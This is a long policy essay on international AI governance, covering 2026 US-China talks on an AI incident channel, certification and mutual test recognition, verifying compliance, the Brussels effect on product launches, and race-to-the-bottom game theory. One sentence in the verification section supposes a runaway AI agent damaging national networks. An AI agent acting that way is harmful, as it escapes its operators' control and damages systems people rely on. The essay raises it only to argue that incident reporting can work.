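US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident-alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). A spokesman for China's commerce ministry then told reporters that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

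Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit that week. The two governments agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House gave the deadline as "by November". The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while China's foreign ministry continued to use "AI".

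On 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke, but only in general terms, calling for cooperation on trade, technology and culture and for careful handling of differences (Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) carried both speeches). China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing before release.

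A week later, EconoTimes noted, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should follow a warning. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash. These would involve different officials, so the two governments can hardly staff the channel until they define an incident.

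Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

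No written statement released after the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Czech site Centrum.cz reported in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control but no specific limits on military systems. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but without a Chinese text, nobody who wasn't at the talks can tell whether Xi thinks he agreed to it.

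It is also unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the two sides had settled on 27 November. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had led the first round. Neither government appears to have confirmed a meeting that day or announced a result. The officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Either way, November apparently ended without a published definition of an incident, a list of contacts or a shared method for testing models.

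The chip dispute made the talks more awkward, but both leaders still discussed AI risks in Shenzhen. Washington issued its rule on rented computing power on 16 November, three days before they met, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial from the week before, had already accused the US of urging cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. The two leaders seem able to separate shared dangers from their rivalry, at least while neither has to give up anything valuable.

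Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. He told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the Chinese and American governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Officials in both countries already examine some models before release, so the talks could build on existing practice.

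### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Governments can warn each other of incidents without having any rules for developers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a far more demanding arrangement in which an international organisation would certify states instead of companies or models.

Member states would first agree on a minimum standard for the oversight of civilian AI. Each would write the standard into its own law and supervise its own developers. The organisation's auditors would then check whether the law meets the standard and whether the national regulator has the powers and staff to enforce it. A state that failed and did not fix the problems would lose its certificate or be refused one. Members would refuse products whose supply chains include AI from that state and stop selling it key inputs such as specialised chips.

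Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits national aviation authorities, and the United States restricts new services by airlines from countries whose oversight falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, similarly publishes lists of states with weak controls on money laundering, which makes banks elsewhere wary of customers in those states.

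Under this design, the international body would not need to understand every new model, and states would not have to show their companies' code to foreign inspectors. A developer would gain little by moving to a country with lax rules, because it would lose its customers in the member states and perhaps its supply of chips.

Founding the organisation is the hard part. Without a binding federal law on frontier safety, the United States would probably fail any worthwhile standard. If the EU, Japan and Britain founded the organisation without the United States, they would have to refuse the American models that many of their businesses depend on, and few companies would believe they would do it. The founders could set a weak standard that the United States already meets and tighten it later, but the United States might then have little reason to accept the tighter version.

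Control over inputs would give a smaller group some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. But Taiwan does not belong to ICAO or most other UN bodies, because China objects. An organisation that wanted both China's membership and Taiwan's chip factories would need an arrangement for Taiwan that China would accept.

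Import bans also work better for aircraft than for AI. Customs officers can't tell whether an engineer used a model from an uncertified country to design a car part, and people can download published weights from abroad.

### Mutual recognition of tests

Governments that already trust each other could begin with a narrower agreement to accept each other's test results. Suppose UK AISI wants to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Under a recognition agreement, it would use a method that its Japanese and Korean counterparts had approved, and send them the full results in confidence. They would accept those results instead of repeating the tests. Each country would still run its own checks where local conditions matter, such as whether the safeguards work in Korean, and would decide for itself what to do about the model.

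American and European drug regulators have an arrangement like this. They rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories but decide separately whether to approve a medicine. They spent years assessing each other's inspectors before relying on them.

If national testing institutes accepted each other's results, developers would not have to repeat the same test in ten countries, and the few people who can evaluate a frontier model would spend less time duplicating work. But if one institute missed a danger, all the others would miss it too. Developers might also take their models to whichever institute was easiest to satisfy. Governments could reduce both problems by assigning models to institutes at random and repeating some of the tests.

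Nine countries and the EU founded a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea belong to it, but China does not. A year later it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members compare methods by testing the same systems, and in 2025 they examined how well AI agents resisted being used for data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks. This work helps explain why two laboratories get different results from the same model, which they need to know before either can rely on the other's findings. So far the members do not formally accept each other's results, and most of the institutes cannot require developers to have their models tested.

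The United Nations covers many more countries but has produced less technical work. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which has any power over developers. The panel's 40 experts are to assess the evidence on AI without telling governments what to do. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

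The two leading AI powers disagree about the UN's role. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that China values the UN's central role and wants a fair global system for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The United States voted against the membership of the UN's AI panel in February 2026, when 117 countries voted for it. Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported. For the next two years at least, an agreement that needs both countries will more likely come from direct talks than from the UN.

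### Proposals to slow down together

Some people in the industry want states to coordinate on speed as well as on safeguards. Employees of AI companies called for coordinated pacing in an open letter in July 2026. In September, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside each company, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that governments around the world cooperate.

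A company can admit outside evaluators on its own, but companies that agree with competitors to delay their products may break competition law unless a government authorises the agreement. Even if American companies slowed down together, they would still want to know what Chinese companies were doing, which is why Amodei's proposals end with steps for governments to take.

Any such agreement needs a measure of the pace of AI development that both sides can observe. Training compute would be one, and the agreement could limit it. Amodei proposed in November that companies wait before using a new model to improve its successors. This would target the dangerous step more directly, but the wait would take place entirely inside the company, where a foreign government would have great difficulty checking it.

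### Which promises outsiders can check

States rarely give up something valuable on trust, so each proposal depends partly on whether one government can tell if another is keeping its promises. Promises about deployment range from easy to nearly impossible to check.

| Promise | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and test results | Whether the company has published them | Whether they are complete and true |
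| Keep a dangerous model off the public market | Whether anyone can buy or download it | Private access for an army or a favoured company |
| Keep safeguards on a hosted model | How the model responds to requests from an ordinary account | Whether other customers get a version with weaker safeguards |
| Do not publish a model's weights | Whether they have appeared online | Copies shared privately or stolen |
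| Limit internal use | Whether a large data centre exists and roughly how much power it draws | What its chips are computing |
| Warn others of incidents | Whether a warning arrived | Incidents that nobody reported |

Open weights are a hard case because the breach is complete once the weights are published. Publication is easy to see, and anyone can download the model and test it thoroughly with its safeguards removed, so inspectors would have better evidence than they could get about a hosted service. But in most arms control agreements, a state that catches a violation early can respond before the other side gains much from it. After weights are published, other states could only punish the developer's government. That government could also claim that thieves had leaked the weights, and outsiders might be unable to disprove it.

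A breach involving internal use would be hard to detect. Training is easier to notice because it takes far more hardware than running the finished model. To reach 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips, assuming they ran at 40 per cent of their top speed. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so two ordinary servers with eight chips each could hold a copy. A company would need many more copies to automate its research, but it could spread them across buildings that also serve ordinary customers.

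*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors might verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. The developer would keep enough records to prove how it had trained the model in the snapshot, and governments would track sales of advanced chips so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. This could support a limit on training, but someone would first have to build the mechanism into the chips and persuade both countries to trust it. It would be less useful for a limit on internal use, because the same weights could be used to answer a customer's question or to design the next model.

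Resident inspectors could look at both. Under a 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for years to check what came through the gate. Evaluators inside AI companies would be in a roughly similar position, but they would need access to logs as well as doors, because a model can be sent out over a network. The evaluators Amodei has in mind come from independent organisations. Beijing would have to believe an American evaluator's report about an American company or get its own people inside, which US officials would surely regard as an invitation to steal the weights.

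The military understanding that Bessent described has the same weakness. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An outsider examining the wreckage after a strike could not tell whether an officer had considered the target carefully or approved a machine's choice in two seconds.

States can make useful agreements even with weak verification if cheating would gain them little. A government has few reasons to hide a runaway AI agent that is damaging its own networks as well as a rival's, so a channel for reporting such incidents could work without inspectors. A promise to slow down AI development would need stronger verification, because a state that cheated successfully might gain a large advantage.

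### When talks become a reason to wait

Critics fear that governments will use negotiations as an excuse to delay regulation. A company that dislikes a proposed law can ask legislators to wait for the international standard, and a minister can point to the next summit whenever someone demands action at home. A law that applies only once other countries act might never take effect, while the legislators who passed it could still take credit.

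The EU faced this problem with aviation. In 2012 it began to make airlines pay for the carbon emissions of flights into and out of Europe. The United States, China and India objected, and within a year the EU had suspended the charge for most flights to and from other continents so that ICAO, the UN aviation agency, could negotiate a global scheme. The scheme ICAO agreed in 2016 was weaker than the EU's, since under it airlines mainly offset the growth in their emissions. The EU later extended its suspension to the end of 2026.

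Supporters of agreement can instead argue that the EU's law gave other governments a reason to settle after ICAO had discussed aviation emissions for years without much result. On that reading, the EU's mistake was to suspend its law before it had a good agreement in return. Legislators could avoid this by making a rule take effect on a fixed date unless an equivalent international one is already in force. They could also separate the rules that depend on other states from those that don't. Requiring incident reports gives a state useful information even if no other state does the same, but a state that orders its developers to slow down may achieve very little alone.

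The American government has shown that it can act on AI while negotiating with China. It restricted China's access to rented chips three days before Trump met Xi, and the meeting went ahead. If officials can tighten export controls during a negotiation, they can hardly claim that the negotiation prevents them from requiring safety tests at home.

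## Whether strict rules drive companies or products away

When a country regulates AI before others do, opponents of strict rules expect companies to leave the market, or to launch late and with fewer features, so that residents lose the technology. Supporters expect companies to follow the strict rules everywhere, because one product is cheaper to build and maintain than two. Each prediction has been right about some products, and fairly simple arithmetic explains much of the difference.

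### Five conditions for the Brussels effect

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the name "Brussels effect" to the spread of EU rules through companies' own choices. In her account, a state's rules spread this way if five conditions hold:

- its market is so large that companies do not want to lose it;
- it has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them;
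- its rules are stricter than those of other states;
- the rules apply to something that can't easily move, such as sales to consumers, who rarely emigrate to buy a product;
- companies find it hard or expensive to make one version for the strict market and another for everyone else.

A few months before ChatGPT appeared, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied a version of these conditions to the first draft of the EU's AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 per cent or more and expected the Act to be stricter than American law. They also widened the first condition, because a rule can spread only through companies that sell in several countries. Multinationals dominate AI as a whole, but many of the draft's high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and border control, have mostly national suppliers.

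"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence", a 2022 paper on the EU's draft AI Act, tentatively concluded that companies would follow some parts of the Act worldwide. The draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models, but the paper suggested that developers might adapt such models for all customers if compliance required changes to training.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is a well-known case of the Brussels effect, but the effect was only partial. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58 per cent of popular websites offered American users both the right to delete their data and the right to take it elsewhere, which US federal law did not require.

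### The arithmetic of staying or leaving

Suppose a company earns a yearly profit r in the strict market before it pays for compliance. Following the rule worldwide would cost it g, including any sales it loses elsewhere because the product is worse. Making and maintaining a separate version for the strict market would cost s. The company stays if r is at least as large as the smaller of g and s. If it stays, it applies the rule worldwide when g is no larger than s.

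The figures in this table are invented and in millions of dollars a year.

| r | g | s | What the company does | Profit left from the strict market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 200 | Follows the rule worldwide | 180 |
| 300 | 120 | 60 | Makes a separate local version | 240 |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | Leaves, because even the cheaper option would lose 10 | 0 |

Companies have responded to regional rules by applying them worldwide, changing their products only in that region, or withdrawing from it. Google, Facebook and other large platforms applied the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech worldwide, according to Siegmann and Anderljung. Tesla used a software update to reduce what its Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. When the GDPR took effect, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers, who presumably brought in too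 little advertising revenue to justify the work of complying.

The rules most likely to spread are also more likely to make a company leave. Suppose a market is worth 100 to a company, and complying worldwide would cost it 120. If a local version costs 60, the company stays and earns 40. If a local version costs 200, complying worldwide is cheaper but still costs more than the market is worth, so the company leaves. A legislature that only wants to protect its own residents should therefore prefer rules that companies can apply locally, while one that hopes to change products everywhere must accept a higher risk of losing some of them.

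Companies are more likely to skip a small country if its rules require a separate version of their product. If profit rose in proportion to population, a product that earned 300 in the EU would earn about 19 in Australia, so a company would not spend 60 on an Australian version. But if Australia copied the EU's rule, the company could sell its EU version there at little extra cost. Siegmann and Anderljung expect countries that trade heavily with the EU to copy some of its AI law partly for this reason.

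A company saves money by releasing one version worldwide only if that version can satisfy every country's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier rules agree in outline but differ in scope and key definitions. These differences raise g, because a company has to meet several definitions at once, and make separate versions relatively more attractive.

Companies can also launch late, an option the basic formula leaves out. In a market worth 300 a year, a five-month delay costs 125, which may be cheaper than rushing the compliance work or risking a fine.

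Companies can also stay in a market and comply badly. A company that expects a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 400 loses 40 on average by ignoring a rule, which is less than the cost of the cheap local version in the table. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Dublin group AIAL, reviews the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires. Most providers that had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, did not say which version, so outsiders could not tell which pages were in the training data. If few companies leave a market, the rules may be tolerable, or the companies may not expect anyone to enforce them.

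### Duties on the model and duties on the product

For AI, s depends mostly on how early in development a company has to make the change. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish between early and late "forking", where forking means splitting one product into two. If a rule affects the training data, the company may have to train a second model for the strict market, which would be extremely expensive for a frontier model. A company can comply with a rule that chatbots introduce themselves as machines by adding a sentence for users with European internet addresses.

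Duties that apply to the one trained model therefore tend to have effects beyond the country that imposes them. When a developer tests a model's ability to help make a pathogen, the result applies in every country. It can't usefully protect only the European copy of the weights from theft, because a thief needs just one copy. Most of the safety framework and testing duties in the EU's Code of Practice are of this kind, as are most of California's.

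A company can more easily limit its compliance to one country when the rules cover features and filters. It can switch off image generation, block certain answers, label synthetic pictures or check users' ages only in that country. Many safeguards against misuse can also vary by country. Classifiers are separate from the main model, so a company could in principle run strict ones for users in France and looser ones for users in Australia.

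This pattern has a gap, because a company could launch in the United States first and finish its European tests later, before launching in France. The tests would cover the same model, but only after Americans had started using it. Evaluation duties are most likely to protect people elsewhere when a company wants to launch everywhere on the same day.

There is little direct evidence on whether companies run one safety policy or several. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 in December 2025 while keeping its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. This suggests a company can separate what it promises a regulator from what it promises the public, although both documents cover the same models. Nobody appears to have systematically compared the main developers' frameworks to see which practices apply in only one market.

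### How often models reach Europe late

The best measurement so far comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7 per cent. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK.

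Europeans rarely had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Users in the UK never waited, and users in the EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus. European software developers could still use the model through its programming interface from the first day.

GovAI's researchers then used public sources to judge the cause of each of the 68 cases in the two markets. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other factors, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. This supports the claim that regulation delays products, but the law mainly responsible was the GDPR, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

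Data protection law is a problem for AI developers because they train models on text and pictures containing personal information, and regulators have questioned whether this is lawful. In April 2025, for example, Ireland's data protection authority opened an investigation into how X used its European users' public posts to train the Grok models, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

The EU and the UK have very similar data protection laws, which makes the difference between them informative. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance from regulators on how the law applies to language models. If that is right, governments could avoid some delays by answering companies' questions sooner, without weakening any rule.

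Delays have also become rarer. GovAI found that no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 arrived late in either market, although the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied since the previous August. This is modest evidence against the prediction that those duties would drive models away. However, the data end two months before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. The study has not had formal peer review, and companies do not always publicly give their real reasons for delays.

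### Assistants and other products

Finished products have had more trouble reaching strictly regulated markets than models have. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (October 2026) reported that three new AI assistants, Apple's Siri AI, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU. Assistants like these read people's messages or act on their behalf, so they raise more questions about personal data and device access than a chatbot that only answers questions.

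Siri AI provides unusually clear evidence of which law is responsible. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports Apple's claim that EU regulators rejected every proposal it made for bringing the assistant to iPhones and iPads. Yet Europeans can use it on a Mac, according to Heute's *Apple-KI*.

The Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, requires Apple to open iPhones and iPads to rival assistants but does not cover the Mac. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to all three devices, so neither easily explains why Apple's assistant is missing only from iPhones and iPads.

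Most earlier products eventually reached Europe. Infobae's *Apple aplazaría varios meses la llegada de Siri AI* (2026) describes how long Europeans waited for Apple Intelligence, the company's first set of AI features, and TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* gives the delays for Google and Meta products.

| Product | Delay in the EU | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | About five months, until late March 2025 | Infobae |
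| Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results | Nine months, and then only in eight member states at first | TechRepublic |
| Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | 18 months | TechRepublic |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Still missing in October 2026; late March 2027 in the best case | Heute |

OpenAI's video generator Sora was unavailable in both the EU and the UK in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI launched it in both at the end of February. Euronews (2025) lists a non-AI product, Meta's social network Threads, among those that reached the EU late or with fewer features.

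Companies and commentators have blamed different laws for product delays in Europe. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that people blamed the Digital Markets Act for Apple's delays, the GDPR for Meta's and the AI Act for OpenAI's. GovAI's later review found good support for the GDPR explanation but not for the one involving the AI Act, most of which did not yet apply in 2024. People who say "Europe's AI rules" delay products often mean privacy and competition law, so weakening the AI Act's safety duties would probably not have brought most of these products to Europe sooner.

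Companies also have an interest in making a law look harmful. Many European policymakers believe that American companies hold products back to make a political point, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. According to appgefahren's *Siri AI lässt Europa weiter warten*, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman suspects that Apple may be using customers' frustration to pressure the Commission. Nobody has proved this, but it could make financial sense. For example, if a five-month delay costs a company 125 and a weaker rule would save it 100 a year for five years, the delay pays off when its chance of changing the rule is above one in four.

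Even a short delay can hurt businesses that wanted to build on the product. In a survey by ACT, an app developers' association partly funded by Apple, six in ten technology start-ups and small firms in the EU and UK reported delayed access to frontier models. More than a third of developers said they had to remove or downgrade features. The six-in-ten figure is much higher than GovAI's 11 per cent, but the two measure different things, since one late model can affect thousands of firms.

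ACT also estimates the average loss at €94,000 to €322,000 per firm each year. That estimate deserves more caution because the firms had to guess what they would have earned with a product they did not have, and the association campaigns against these rules.

### Threats to leave and actual departures

Companies have complained about AI laws far more often than they have left because of them. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more than 160 executives from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus warned EU legislators in an open letter that the AI Act could bring high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Their warning may have been sincere, but it is evidence of what they feared, not of companies leaving.

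In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September and later signed the EU's Code of Practice. Legislators changed the draft Act in the meantime, so the threat may have influenced the law even though OpenAI stayed.

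No frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters or its main research because of an AI law. A company usually gains little by moving. If Mistral moved from Paris to San Francisco, it would have the same duties to its customers in Lyon under the AI Act.

Californians had a similar argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a stricter bill. OpenAI warned that the bill could push engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would cover companies doing business in California wherever they were headquartered. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could test OpenAI's prediction.

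Moving helps a company avoid only those rules that depend on where it does its work. In regulatory arbitrage, a company arranges its business so that weaker rules apply. An AI developer might do this by training models or using them internally in a country that regulates neither activity. Siegmann and Anderljung expected research to leave the EU if the AI Act covered it directly, and legislators largely exempted it. Dario Amodei has proposed letting the US government block training and making companies wait before using a new model in their own research. These rules would give companies a much stronger reason to move than a duty to publish a safety framework would. A company that moved would still need a country with enough chips and electricity, and American export controls on chips limit its options.

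Investment may also shift without any company leaving. Siegmann and Anderljung thought compliance costs would more often affect where companies built new factories than make them move existing ones. The same could be true of AI. A founder from Munich who starts her company in San Francisco isn't counted as a departure, and she may have moved for investors, colleagues or taxes rather than to avoid the AI Act. The evidence from the GDPR is mixed. Interviews with German start-ups that relied on personal data did not settle whether the law had helped or harmed innovation, while other research found that it favoured large companies.

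### How open weights change the calculation

If a company publishes a model's weights, Europeans can download the version meant for Americans, so the company can't effectively restrict them to a separate one. It can follow the European rule worldwide, or it can formally exclude Europe while the model circulates there anyway.

Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe in April 2025, according to TechRepublic. The licence denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the models directly, though Europeans could still use products that others had built on them. Withholding open weights in this way mainly affects the people least likely to misuse a model, because a bank in Frankfurt would probably obey the licence, while a criminal in the same city could get a copy from another website.

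Developers that give their models away may also earn little in the strict market, in which case r is small and they would lose little by leaving. But some make money from cloud services or want European customers later. The Commission sent some of its August information requests to Chinese companies, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). The Commission has not named these companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them publish open weights.

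The distinction between duties on the model and duties on features matters even more for open models. If the EU required developers to leave certain virology data out of training, the omission would affect every copy of a compliant open model, inside and outside the EU. A required filter would protect almost nobody, since any user could remove it. Strict rules on training could therefore have their widest effect through open models, provided developers complied.

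### Evidence that would settle the question

The simplest improvement would be to continue GovAI's count past the start of enforcement in August 2026. The UK makes a useful comparison because it has similar data protection law but no AI Act. If models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations began to reach the EU later than the UK, while smaller models still reached both on the same day, the AI Act's heavier duties on larger models would be the most likely cause. If assistants arrived late but the models they run on did not, privacy and competition law would remain the better explanation.

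Data on training compute could show whether companies are avoiding strict rules. If several companies trained models with just under 10²⁵ operations and few used just over that amount, they would probably be changing their plans to escape the heavier duties above that threshold. Researchers would need reliable compute figures to check this, and companies now publish few.

Researchers could test whether the AI Act causes relocation by tracking where developers hire new research staff and where founders register new companies, then comparing these patterns with those of similar software firms that the Act does not cover. Counting only the headquarters that have moved would miss most of the relevant changes.

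Evidence for the Brussels effect would have to come from inside the companies. The most useful documents would be a single model's launch calendars and test records, which the Commission could request. If a company finished its European safety tests before it launched the model in the United States, and would otherwise have skipped them, the EU's rule protected Americans too. If it ran the tests only after the American launch, or had planned to run them anyway, the rule did little for anyone outside Europe.

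## Whether one state's restraint gives its rivals the lead

A country can keep all its companies and products and still fall behind if foreign developers advance while its own wait for permission. Most people who raise this danger have the United States and China in mind. They argue that American developers lead Chinese ones by some number of months, and that a safety rule would delay each American model while China delayed none of its own. If the delay were as long as the lead, China would catch up, and the United States would lose an economic and military advantage that it might never regain.

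Dario Amodei accepts much of this, although he wants AI development to slow down. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects "will pull ahead". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. If people think a small lead is too fragile to risk, and still won't give up any of a large one because it is so valuable, they will never find a good time to regulate.

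### Two versions of the race

Game theory shows why two governments might both refuse to regulate even if both would prefer a world with rules. The payoffs in this table are invented numbers that represent everything a government cares about, and higher is better.

| Payoff to one state | Both regulate | Only this state regulates | Only the rival regulates | Neither regulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
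| Ignoring accidents | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| After subtracting expected accident losses | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival regulates, a state gets 3 by regulating too and 4 by abstaining. If the rival abstains, the state gets 1 by regulating and 2 by abstaining. Each state does better by abstaining whatever the other does, so both abstain and get 2, when they would have got 3 if both had regulated. A mutual promise to regulate doesn't help by itself, because each state still gains by breaking it.

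The second row includes the harm that untested models do to the state that deploys them. A state that abstains from regulating while its rival regulates loses 1.5, assuming it hosts most of the world's risky systems. If both abstain and share the market, each loses 0.5. Mutual regulation is now stable, because a state whose rival regulates gets 3 by regulating and only 2.5 by abstaining. But mutual abstention is stable too, because a state that regulates alone gets 1, less than the 1.5 it gets when both abstain.

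Which of the two happens depends on how much each government trusts the other to regulate. If a government thinks its rival will regulate with probability p, its expected payoff is 1 + 2p from regulating and 1.5 + p from abstaining, so regulating is better if p is above one half. In the first game, regulating is never better, however likely the rival is to regulate.

The result depends heavily on the size of the accident losses. If each state lost more than 1 to accidents when both abstained, a state would do better to regulate even if its rival never did. If a state that abstained alone lost less than 1 to accidents, the prisoner's dilemma would return. People who disagree about the race may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous the models are. The table also leaves out harm that crosses borders. A state that regulates alone might still suffer from its rival's accidents, which would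 make regulating alone less attractive.

Governments also make this choice repeatedly. Suppose each state in the first game would regulate until the other stopped, and then never regulate again. The state that stopped first would gain 1 immediately and lose 1 in every later round, so it should keep its rules if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. Cooperation becomes much harder if leaders believe that the first country to build a very powerful system will win for good, because they expect no later rounds.

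### Rivals, secrecy and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams of developers. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

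Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the parameter µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses full safety. Adding teams or enmity therefore reduces safety.

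Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The values in the table come from their formulas with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
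| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More competitors usually make a race more dangerous. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

Teams can become less cautious when they know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, which supports Amodei's view that a larger lead leaves more room for caution.

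The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn about each other's capability but not each other's precautions, and they can't make agreements. The model's results are therefore not a reason for governments to stop developers from publishing safety plans. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust and joint projects could reduce enmity and let teams agree to behave more safely than they would in the race.

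The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release comparable AI systems within months of each other and then start on the next. It includes no government that sets a minimum level of safety. The model explains why competition can make developers less careful, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most published estimates compare the best closed models, which are American, with the best open-weight ones, which are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that open models trailed by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Its researchers measured the lag for each day by counting back to the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better than that day's best open model.

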